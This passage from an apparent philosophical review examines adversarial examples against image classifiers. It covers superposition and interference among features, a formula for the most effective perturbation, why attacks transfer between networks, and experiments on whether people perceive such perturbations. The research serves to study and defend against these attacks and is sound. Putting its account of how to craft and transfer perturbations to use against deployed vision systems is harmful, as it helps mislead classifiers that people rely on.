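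- **Insensitivity to background conditions.** Non-robust features are weak here almost by definition, since a small change can reverse them. The weakness matters less where nobody is trying to deceive the network, but blur and noise occur without an attacker.

Control may matter more than any of these. Buckner cites the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton's complaint that his colleagues treat every application as a prediction problem. Biologists who study protein folding also want to diagnose Alzheimer's disease and develop drugs. A feature that predicts a fold is of limited use unless they can also predict what will happen when they change it. If a network could predict what concentration of chaperone molecules (which help proteins fold) would produce a given shape, biologists could make use of a feature they didn't understand.

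### What our ancestors never had to sort

Natural selection could tune our sense of similarity only to differences that our ancestors could detect and that affected their survival. People therefore have some reason to trust their eyes about animals in good light, including the panda. But that history is no reason to expect that the differences ophthalmologists notice in a retinal photograph are the ones that indicate sex, and before their lesson they identified sex no better than chance.

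Protein folding is even further from anything our ancestors had to judge. Buckner cites the biologist Cyrus Levinthal's estimate that an unfolded chain has about 10¹⁴³ possible arrangements, yet it quickly settles into one of a few stable shapes. Philosophers long treated folding as a prime example of emergence, where a whole has properties that people cannot derive from its parts. Scientists relied on "energy landscape" models, which picture a folding chain roughly as a ball rolling downhill. These models are elegant and easy to grasp once explained, but their accuracy seemed unable to improve past a certain point. Buckner sees little reason to think that evolution equipped us for such problems. Quine's defense covered only our "primitive inductions", so it never implied that evolution had.

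If human judgments of similarity are not especially reliable for proteins, then a feature's looking unnatural to us is only weak evidence against it, though it is not evidence for it. A network's features also have no evolutionary history that would give us reason to trust them, so we have to test them. The competition that AlphaFold entered is a better test than most, because entrants must predict structures that laboratories have not yet made public. But it covers only proteins whose structures laboratories can determine, and a method that succeeds on those might still fail on others.

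## Studies of mechanism: detected patterns or internal interference?

Asking whether a fragile feature deserves trust assumes that the network has detected something in the picture. Some researchers suspect that many adversarial examples instead work through interference among features inside the network. A perturbation might slightly increase the activation of many unrelated features, whose combined side effects switch on a feature that has no basis in the picture. The network would then respond as if something familiar were present, and the static added to the panda would not need to resemble anything in photographs of gibbons.

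### Three features in two dimensions

Interference comes from superposition, the storing of more features than a network has dimensions. Suppose a layer has two units, so its activity is a point on a plane, and has to store three features: whiskers, feathers and wheels. Each feature gets a direction of length one. Whiskers point along (1, 0), feathers along (0, 1), and wheels along (0.71, 0.71), halfway between. To store a picture, the network multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds up the results. To read a feature back, it measures how far the point lies along that feature's direction:

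readout of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over the other features i

Here a is a feature's strength and v is its direction. The product vᵢ · vⱼ is the overlap between two directions. It is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Whiskers and feathers don't overlap, but each overlaps with wheels by 0.71. The sum is the interference. To suppress it, the network discards any readout below a threshold, say 0.8.

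| In the picture | Stored point | Whiskers readout | Feathers readout | Wheels readout | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers, strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | Whiskers |
| Feathers, strength 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | Feathers |
| Wheels, strength 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | Wheels |
| Whiskers and feathers, strength 0.6 each | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | Wheels |

The network correctly identifies a feature that occurs alone, but when faint whiskers and faint feathers occur together, it detects wheels, although the picture contains none. Later layers can't correct the error, because wheels of strength 0.85 would produce the same point.

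This way of storing features works as long as whiskers and feathers seldom occur together, but an attacker can combine them. With more features, the attacker needs to change each one only slightly. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, raising those 100 by 0.09 each adds 0.9 to the first feature's readout.

A network with only three features could avoid the problem by spacing their directions evenly in the plane, so that raising one feature lowers the readouts of the other two. But a plane has room for at most four directions without positive overlaps, and a layer of 20 units has room for at most 40. With more features than that, some must reinforce others.

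Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used superposition to explain why a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, such as the unit Olah and colleagues found that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Such a unit does not prove superposition, though. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network may store its features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with its units. Each unit would then respond to several features, but the features would not interfere.

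### Changing the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to reconstruct 100 numbers, each treated as one feature, after passing them through 20 hidden units. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present. If features are usually absent, they rarely interfere with each other, so the network can store more of them.

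They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature appeared, from every example to one in ten. They then attacked the networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. The networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. With Elhage and colleagues' attack, which calculates the worst perturbation from the weights, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

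Vulnerability to an ordinary gradient attack also rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis list the dip among their unexpected findings. It may occur because opposite directions overlap negatively, so raising one feature of a pair can't falsely switch on the other.

The researchers then trained networks on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data. In one pair they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

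Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a full-sized image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces it. They used versions of ResNet18 trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's activity by combining a few directions from a long list. With the same number of active directions, the reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust classifiers, which the researchers took as a sign of less superposition.

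At the last stage of ResNet18, an ordinary picture activated 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, and a picture altered by a strong, many-step attack activated 351. The one-step method from the panda case raised the number only to 128.

Interference would produce a higher count, but a higher count doesn't establish that interference is responsible. An extra feature might be active because it overlaps with others, or because the attacker added a faint trace of the pattern it normally responds to. It may also be an artifact of the autoencoder. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders whose directions hardly moved from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

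Gorton and Lewis explain transfer by proposing that different networks place the same features in superposition with each other. Networks tend to let two features share dimensions if they seldom occur together, which depends on the data. Networks trained on similar data should therefore have similar overlaps and weaknesses. Their theory also explains why perturbations look like static. An attacker raises hundreds of unrelated features, so no single one is recognizable. They did not test either explanation directly.

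### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this account of transfer in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input in their task is a list of numbers, each of which counts as evidence for one class. The right answer is the class with the most total evidence, so it can be calculated without anyone looking at a picture. The network passes the list through a layer with fewer units than there are classes, then computes a score for each class. An attack succeeded only if it changed the network's answer without changing the right answer.

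For such a network, the best perturbation δ of a given length is proportional to

Wᵀ (w_target − w_source)

W holds the weights leading into the narrow layer, and w_target and w_source are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The attack therefore changes each input in proportion to how much that input's direction overlaps with the difference between the two class directions, even if the input is evidence for neither class. Attacks found by a standard search closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions.

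The algebra nearly guarantees this agreement, because in a network that only multiplies and adds, the search follows the same gradient that the formula describes. Varying the amount of superposition was a better test. When the narrow layer had as many units as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When it had two units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

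The same reasoning applies to the whiskers, feathers and wheels. An attacker raises the wheels readout most by changing the strengths of the three features in proportion to their overlaps with wheels (0.71, 0.71 and 1). A perturbation of length 0.1 then raises the readout by 0.141. Half of this rise comes from faint whiskers and feathers through interference, and half comes from real, faint wheels. If the directions were perpendicular, the best attack would change only the wheels, and the rise would be 0.1.

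An efficient attack may therefore use both a detected pattern and interference, which helps to reconcile interference with the retraining experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. A new network trained on pictures with this perturbation, labeled "truck", could learn to connect the faint wheels with trucks, which would help it recognize real ones. The faint whiskers and feathers would not help unless the new network's directions happened to overlap in the same way. The retraining experiments show that perturbations contain useful patterns, but those patterns may only partly explain why the perturbations fool the original network.

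To study how attacks transfer between networks, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with seven classes and two hidden units from different random starting weights. When the evidence for different classes occurred independently, each network arranged the classes around the plane differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% when the classes came in pairs whose evidence occurred together. When the classes formed a circle in which neighbors tended to occur together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

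Ilyas and colleagues also attribute transfer to the data, but they argue that networks learn the same patterns from the pictures. In this experiment, the networks share an arrangement of features, which the data shape only indirectly. This shows that a shared arrangement can be enough for transfer, although photographs may constrain networks less tightly than these artificial data did.

### The same test on photographs

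Stevinson and colleagues also studied vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They inserted a narrow layer of two to ten units before the scores for the ten classes. In one example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. For classes other than the original and target, the correlation between predicted and actual score changes was 0.89 with two units and 0.16 with ten.

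The overlaps therefore help to explain what an attack looks like in a network with a very narrow layer, but they seem to matter much less to whether it succeeds. With two units, the average overlap between classes was 0.61, and the network got 11.5% of pictures right under attack. With ten units, the overlap fell to 0.12, but accuracy under attack was only 13.8%, even though the network got 89.1% of unaltered pictures right. Of the pictures each network classified correctly without an attack, the two-unit network still got about 20% right under attack, and the ten-unit network about 15%.

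The researchers use these figures to argue that narrowing a layer does not make a network worse at everything, since its accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures did fall as the layer narrowed. I think the figures are also evidence against overlap between classes as the main cause of vulnerability in these networks. Features may still interfere in earlier layers, which the measure does not cover. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

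### Weak features and crowded ones

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training might work by reducing the number of features they store. Elimadi tried to explain this reduction by combining interference with Ilyas and colleagues' theory of non-robust features. On this account, adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features. With fewer features to store, the network needs less superposition, so the remaining features interfere with each other less.

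Elimadi used the same small network as Gorton and Lewis, but made 30 of the 100 features 30 times as large as the other 70. Adversarial training discarded the 70 weak features, while ordinary training kept all 100 in the two settings with the sparsest data. The discarded features also had more harmful overlaps than the remaining ones, which tended to lie in opposite pairs.

The result depends heavily on what "non-robust" means here. Ilyas and colleagues define the term by a feature's relation to the label, but this network only reconstructs its input and has no labels, and the non-robust features are the weak ones. The attacker could make a perturbation a tenth as long as the average input, which is more than four times the largest value a weak feature takes. Such an attack could swamp a weak feature even if that feature overlapped with no others. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial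 training discards features an attacker can easily overwhelm, but it doesn't show that interference made them easy to overwhelm.

Elimadi does not separately explain transfer, but the combined account suggests that adversarially trained networks could share weaknesses because they might all keep the same strong features. This would fit the finding that attacks made on such networks transfer unusually well. That finding would be surprising if less superposition simply meant fewer weaknesses to share.

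Larger networks do not always follow the pattern. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) estimates the number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity is spread over its directions. Four equally active directions count as four features, but if one has 97% of the activity and the others 1% each, they count as about 1.2. The amount of superposition is the estimated number of features divided by the number of units in the layer.

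By this measure, adversarial training made the network more robust while increasing the number of features when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare. On harder tasks or in smaller networks, the number fell. Bereska and colleagues found this pattern in several kinds of network, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. Their measure may be no more reliable than the reconstruction error that Gorton and Lewis used, because both depend on how well an autoencoder recovers the features. But the disagreement makes it hard to maintain that robustness always requires less superposition. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks generally.

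### A class that extends in nearly every direction

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study a network's categories instead of its internal features. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with high confidence, usually above 90%. If this set extends in nearly every direction of the space of possible pictures, then every picture is close to some member of the set, and a small perturbation would be enough to move it into the class.

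Since nobody can list the whole set, they drew samples from it. They started with a picture of random static and changed it step by step until the network was confident that it showed, for example, a cat. After repeating this many times, they measured how widely the results were spread:

dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λs are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions. The dimension is 3 if the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, and close to 1 if almost all the variation is in one direction.

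The maximum dimension for CIFAR-10 pictures is 3,072. For an ordinary network with 94.8% accuracy on unaltered pictures, each class had a dimension of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for the photographs of a class. A second method, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbors, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. Because volume grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network classifies exponentially more pictures as cats than people do.

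They found a similar gap in CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. For descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the dimension was over 135,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. They could not statistically distinguish the figure for a string of random letters from the figures for meaningful descriptions.

They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The more robust ones had lower dimensions, though even the best were at about 250. Most of the sampled pictures looked like static, but in the most robust networks, a few classes with particularly low dimensions produced recognizable animals. One network that withstood 71% of attacks produced a horse (dimension 140), a dog (133) and a deer (80).

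### Photographs of cats and pictures people would call cats

The figure of 3,060 depends a good deal on where the search began. By the same formula, a million images of pure static, as many as the study sampled, would have a dimension of about 3,063. If the search has to change the static only slightly before an ordinary network classifies it as a cat, the resulting images will still be almost pure static and will have about the same dimension. In that case, the figure mainly reflects how little the search had to change the static.

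The distances that Salvatore and colleagues report support this interpretation. For the classes with the highest dimensions, the squared distance between the starting picture and the final one was close to zero. For those with the lowest, it was about 600, more than the average of 512 between two random pictures. The method partly produces this link between low dimension and long distance, because a search that moves further from its starting static preserves less of it. The researchers nevertheless present the link as a successful prediction. The link between dimension and robustness has stronger evidence, since other researchers had measured robustness separately, with attacks on photographs.

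They also repeated the search from photographs. The distances were slightly shorter, but the networks ranked in the same order, which supports using static to study how close a class is. They report only distances for these searches, so the results do not provide a new estimate of dimension.

The human side of the comparison is uncertain too. People recognize cats in drawings and silhouettes as well as in photographs, and they recognize cats in impossible colors or through heavy television static. A figure based on photographs therefore underestimates the range of pictures people would call cats, and nobody has measured by how much.

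Adding mild noise to the photographs would not close the gap. If pixel values within a class have a standard deviation of 0.25, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would raise the dimension only from 10 to about 13. A fairer comparison would use the same procedure for people as for networks. Researchers could start from static and add a cat shape until people were confident they saw a cat. The resulting images might still contain a lot of static, and their dimension could be far above 10. But they would also contain a visible cat, unlike most of the networks' samples.

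The network's set leaves out many pictures that a network would ordinarily recognize. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident in the photographs they classify correctly, so a threshold of 90% excludes most of those photographs. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity score of 0.6, although real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple description such as "an image of a cat". The CLIP samples therefore represent only pictures that match the text far better than ordinary photographs do.

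The mismatch remains, because networks confidently label static as a cat and people don't, as Nguyen and colleagues had already shown with their evolved images. The newer study adds that such images lie close to almost any starting point. This could explain why attacks are so easy to find, but it doesn't explain why they transfer between networks. Two networks can each have a "cat" region near every photograph and still require different perturbations to reach it.

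### A false report or a loose category

Interference is a reason to describe an adversarial example as an error in a familiar feature. The direction for wheels normally responds to wheels, and faint whiskers and feathers activate it only because the layer has too few units. With a third unit, the network could separate the three features, and the direction would still respond to wheels. This suggests treating the response to whiskers and feathers as a side effect rather than part of what the direction represents. In a real network, however, the directions have no labels. Researchers would have to establish what a feature represents, for example with the tests Olah and colleagues used for curves, before they could call its activity false.

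A very wide class is harder to interpret. If a network responds to cats and a vast range of static, one could say either that it has a different concept, which covers both, or that it detects cats badly. When steam, dust and burnt toast all set off a smoke alarm, people normally call it a poor fire detector, not a good detector of some stranger category, because they judge it by its purpose, as with the thermometer on the sunny wall.

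The result for random letters is a reason for caution about the different-concept reading. If a meaningless string gives CLIP a class about as wide as "a photo of a bedroom" does, the width can't come from anything particular to the idea of a bedroom. It may reflect how easily a search can raise the model's score for any target. To support the claim that the static belongs to a concept, researchers would need to find it playing the same role as real bedrooms in another task, for instance by leading a model to predict a bed or a window in the rest of the picture.

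## Experiments on people: what they see and how they sort it

Arguments from adversarial examples usually assume that people can't see the perturbation and that they wouldn't choose the network's label. Experimenters can test both assumptions, and either can be true without the other. A person might notice static all over the panda and still call it a panda, or might lean slightly toward the network's label without noticing anything.

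### Spotting altered pictures

The simplest test is to ask people to identify altered pictures. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations but noticed larger ones fairly often.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested an attack on models that answer questions about pictures. Participants saw 50 pictures, half of them perturbed, and labeled each one "perturbed" or "clean". They caught 42% of the perturbed pictures when ε was 16 steps on the 255-step scale, and 27.4% when it was 8. These rates have to be compared with how often participants labeled clean pictures "perturbed", because someone who gave that label to 42% of all pictures at random would also catch about 42% of the perturbed ones.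 Participants mislabeled clean pictures more often at the smaller ε.

In a second test, ten people looked at 40 perturbed pictures. They believed that only half were perturbed, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because they picked half of the pictures, the four rates had to average 50%, so the test can rank the attacks but can't show how visible any of them is.

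Some attackers set no limit on the change to each pixel and try to keep the picture looking natural instead, for example by recoloring a wall. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had people rate how modified such pictures looked. They counted an attack as imperceptible if the average rating stayed within 0.2 points of the rating for real photographs. They tested six attacks with 346 participants, and none met this standard.

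### A glimpse of a spider

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made the first well-known attempt to fool people with a network's adversarial examples, described in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They used perturbations with an ε of 32, which people could notice on the screen. They optimized each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, after adding to each network a layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does.

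Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns that interrupted processing. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures in which they had flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, to check whether the original perturbation did more than degrade the picture. The flipped perturbation looks just as noisy, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

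People made more errors with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with the upright one, and the results were similar for broccoli and cabbage and for spiders and snakes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and puts the rise in the error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points.

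On other trials, both available answers were wrong. For example, participants might see an airplane perturbed toward "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of classes, they chose the attacker's target class more than half the time. Loss of image quality alone would not favor one wrong answer over the other, so this is better evidence that the perturbation contained something resembling the target class.

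Elsayed and colleagues report that people with unlimited time generally still recognized the original object. Veerabadran and colleagues later found a small effect even without a time limit. Fifty people sorting cats and dogs at their own pace got 13.5% wrong with the upright perturbation and 8.9% wrong with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that a large perturbation may simply cover details that distinguish a cat from a dog, which could also explain part of the effect in brief viewing.

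### Which omelet looks more like a cat?

When a perturbation is small and people have plenty of time, they nearly always classify a picture by the object they can see in it. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this by showing people two versions of the same picture side by side, for as long as they liked, and asking which looked more like a given class. Both versions might show an omelet, one perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". People can't use the omelet to choose between them, since it is plainly visible in both. The perturbation size, ε, ranged from 2 to 16.

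In this experiment, 389 people chose the version the networks favored 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. People chose differently from the same pair of pictures when asked which was more trucklike, so they could not always have been choosing the sharper or less distorted picture. Two companion experiments gave similar results. The preference was again 5 to 7 points when people compared a perturbation with its mirror image, and 3 to 5 points when they compared a cat perturbed to look more like a cat with one perturbed to look less like one.

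The effect grew with ε but was still present at the smallest value, 2, where people chose the expected omelet on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%.

Veerabadran and colleagues also had people choose between a transformer's perturbation and a convolutional network's, both aimed at the same class. People picked the transformer's 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The transformer's perturbations followed the outlines of objects more closely, and stronger edges went with a stronger preference. People may therefore be responding partly to faint changes in contours, which human vision normally uses.

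### Does a two-point lean count as seeing?

People would score 52% if they knew the answer on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest, or if every choice they made was very slightly biased toward the answer. We can't tell which from the average alone. A single participant would need about 2,400 trials before a 52% rate could be distinguished from guessing.

In perception research, choosing correctly more often than chance is the usual evidence that someone has detected a signal, whether or not they report seeing anything. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and deny seeing an object, yet they can often point to it. Most of us would hesitate to say that they see it, so it seems best to say that their visual system detects the object and to keep "perceive" for cases where the person has some awareness of it. People detect a perturbation with an ε of 2 under these viewing conditions,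 so it isn't strictly an imperceptible signal as defined here, but the 52% rate doesn't establish that anyone perceives it in this sense.

It would help to ask people how confident they are after each choice. If they were right more often when they felt sure, they would have some access to the signal. Another approach is to let them decline to answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test with a "Cannot tell" button, which its designers added because a forced choice mixes recognition with lucky guesses. But people who felt they were guessing would press the button, so the data would miss any preference too weak for them to notice.

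These patterns push people, very weakly, toward the same familiar category as networks, which counts against the idea that the patterns mean something only to networks. This doesn't show that the omelet looks like a cat to anyone.

### Thinking like a machine

Zhou and Firestone (2019) studied how people sort adversarial images whose patterns they can easily see. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, they told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. Many of the pictures were the evolved images of Nguyen and colleagues, who had called them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

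People matched the machine more often than chance in all eight experiments. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants did so. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalyzed the data and calculated how often the average participant matched the machine.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
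| Evolved images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved images, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same, but asking "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static, eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits, nine labels | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small perturbed patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
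| Three-dimensional objects with altered surfaces | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures can differ widely. With 48 images and 48 labels, a participant who matched the machine twice counted as above chance, and so did half of those who matched it once. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of participants guessing at random would count as above chance by this rule. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on even half the images.

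Agreement also varied greatly from image to image. The evolved "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, and people labeled it as one. In the first experiment with 48 labels, agreement was no higher than chance for 21 of the images. The machine's label was on average the ninth most popular human choice.

### Looking like a bagel and looking to be one

Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants recognized the objects. People probably couldn't have named most of them without the list of labels. They distinguished between looking like something and looking to be it, a distinction Buckner later illustrated with an inkblot. One golden blob looks like a bagel, or at least more like a bagel than a baseball, but nobody would mistake it for a real bagel. A person can say that it resembles a bagel but isn't one, while the classifier can only answer "bagel".

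The network was more than 99% confident in its answer, but Zhou and Firestone argue that it could still have been judging only resemblance. Such figures come from the softmax function, which could turn human votes into high confidence too. If 60 people chose "bagel" and 50 chose "pretzel", a softmax applied to these counts would give "bagel" 99.995%. Applied to shares of the vote, say 0.30 and 0.25, it would give about 51%. The percentage depends on the scale of the inputs, so it doesn't show whether a network takes the blob for a real bagel.

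Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could see a gibbon in the altered panda image even if they had to choose. They suggest that the reason may be the limits of human vision, which can't resolve such slight differences in contrast, rather than people's concepts. If so, we can learn little from the example about how people and networks sort what they both detect.

### How much agreement is left?

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from superficial features. For example, one evolved image that the machine labelled "volcano" contained an orange curve. People choosing between "volcano" and three random labels can often eliminate the other three. But a lighter, a missile and a table lamp could also account for an orange curve. When the alternatives also fit the image's features, people agreed with the machine's label an average of 28.5% of the time across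 ten images, where guessing would give 25%. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time.

The researchers also showed 100 people five evolved images for each class and had them choose the one most like the class and the one least like it. A new group matched the network's labels well above chance on the most similar images and below chance on the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. In another experiment, the researchers generated their own static images and asked people which of three contained a given object. People agreed with the network only at chance, and no single image produced significantly higher agreement.

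Firestone reviewed the paper for the journal *eLife*, which published his comments along with the reply from Dujmović and colleagues. He argued that he and Zhou had concluded only that the images are not totally unrecognizable. By analogy, he argued, if 95% of dieters lose some weight, the diet isn't totally ineffective, however little they lose. Nguyen had told him that the original phrase might have been an overstatement. Firestone also objected that researchers can always lower agreement by picking images and rival labels that people find difficult, whereas he and Zhou had used the images Nguyen and colleagues chose to display.

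Dujmović and colleagues accepted that their findings fit the modest conclusion, but pointed out that Zhou and Firestone had also written of "surprisingly universal agreement" and had treated it as a sign of meaningful similarity between people and networks. The new experiments count against that stronger claim. The modest conclusion still holds, since even Zhou and Firestone's hardest tasks produced more agreement than guessing would. But success on some images is no reason to expect it on adversarial examples in general.

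Firestone found the new static images the most interesting challenge, and suggested that people might have failed on them because of poor acuity. Dujmović and colleagues don't think acuity can be the main difference between human and machine vision, because some attacks work by changing an object's color or pose in ways that people easily see and ignore.

### Images built to divide the models

An adversarially trained network resists small perturbations, so it might also sort pictures more as people do. Earlier work cited in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. When an ordinary and an adversarially trained network disagreed about an image, people tended to side with the adversarially trained one. The 2026 paper examines what happens when two adversarially trained networks disagree.

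They took four strong ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). All had trained against perturbations of up to 4/255, and they still got between 42% and 62% of pictures right under a demanding set of attacks of that size. For each image, the researchers chose two of the models and gave each its own target class, such as "tailed frog" for the first and "lion" for the second. A search then looked for a picture x that made this quantity as small as possible:

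−log p₁(frog | x) − log p₂(lion | x)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give their targets. If both are 0.9, the sum is 0.21. If the second model gives its target, "lion", only 0.1, the sum rises to 2.41. The search therefore succeeds only if each model is confident in a different answer.

Searching among raw pixels tends to produce static that people can't classify. Reznik and colleagues instead searched among the inputs to BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of objects. The search adjusted 130 numbers, 128 that vary the picture and two that set the mixture of two classes. The pictures are often odd, but they all contain something like an object. The researchers used six pairs of models and 56 ordered pairs of classes, and took the three most divisive pictures for each combination, for a total of 1,008 images.

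Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, so each image received ten judgments. They chose between the two target classes without a time limit and marked each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often each prediction matched an individual person's choice.

| Prediction | Match with individual people |
|---|---|
| One of the four models, on images built to divide it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
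| The majority of the other nine people, on the same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| One of the four models, on images built to divide two others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust models, on all images (average) | 67.3% |
| One other person, on all images (average) | 81.3% |

The models matched people at near-chance rates even when participants showed no sign of confusion. On images that all ten people classified alike, the models agreed with them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the range was 48.0% to 52.6%. A comparison that accounted for how strongly each model and each person favored an answer found a weak correspondence for the two convolutional models and no significant one for the transformers.

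### Where the fifty percent comes from

The way the images were selected partly explains this result. On every image, the two models give opposite answers and people can choose only between those answers, so each human choice matches exactly one model. The four models' rates of agreement with people (51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%) therefore have to average 50%. Four different classifiers, even much better ones, would also have averaged 50%.

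The procedure did not force each model to score close to 50%. If one model had drawn its boundaries where people do, people's answers would have matched it more often than the other three. Reznik and colleagues tested this by simulating human answers from each model's preferences in turn. The model that supplied the preferences matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated answers on images built to divide it from the others. No model stood out in this way when real people answered, which is informative because the procedure could have detected one that did.

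The comparison also disadvantages the models. A search had tailored each model's images to that model's weaknesses, but nobody had searched for images that would make a particular participant disagree with everyone else. People may have such individual weaknesses too, as Reznik and colleagues acknowledge, but they are hard to find because an experimenter can't test thousands of images on one person.

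The 17 further models are a fairer test because they played no part in creating or selecting the images. They matched individual people 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. (The majority of nine does better than a single person because individual mistakes cancel out.) The gap is 14 points, give or take about two, so these models don't behave like additional participants. The 67.3% rate doesn't apply to ordinary photographs, because the images come from regions where strong, robust models disagree, and models of similar design and training may well find the same regions difficult.

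### Resisting attacks without sorting as people do

Among the 17 models, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between robustness to attack and agreement with people. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared 118 models on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure similarity to human behavior or to activity in primate brains. The average score for human-like behavior accounted for 7.1% of the variation in robustness under their weakest attack, and for no significant amount under stronger ones. Similarity to brain activity accounted for up to 13%.

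A classifier can withstand every attack and still disagree with people. Suppose pictures are arranged on a line from duck to rabbit. All photographs of ducks lie between 0 and 2, all photographs of rabbits lie between 8 and 10, and an attacker can move a picture by up to 1. A classifier with its boundary anywhere between 3 and 7 labels every photograph correctly, even after an attack. If people put the boundary at 5 and a network puts it at 3.5, they disagree about every picture in between, and nothing in adversarial training pushes the network's boundary toward theirs. A search for disagreements can find any number of them in that gap.

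*Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (Hu, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) measured where people and image classifiers place the boundary between two categories. The researchers generated 300 pictures by mixing the descriptions "a duck" and "a rabbit" in different proportions. People switched from one answer to the other near an even mixture. The eight classifiers tended to switch to "rabbit" while the mixture still contained more duck than rabbit, and most of them switched more abruptly than people did. A second series, from elephant to rabbit, showed smaller shifts.

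### A shifted boundary and a foreign concept

A classifier that calls a picture a rabbit too early is still sorting ducks from rabbits. People also disagree about borderline cases, such as whether a wide vessel without a handle is a cup or a bowl, and we don't conclude that they have different concepts of a cup. Reznik's participants disagreed with each other on nearly a fifth of their judgments, but there was no sign that any of them had an unusual concept of a frog.

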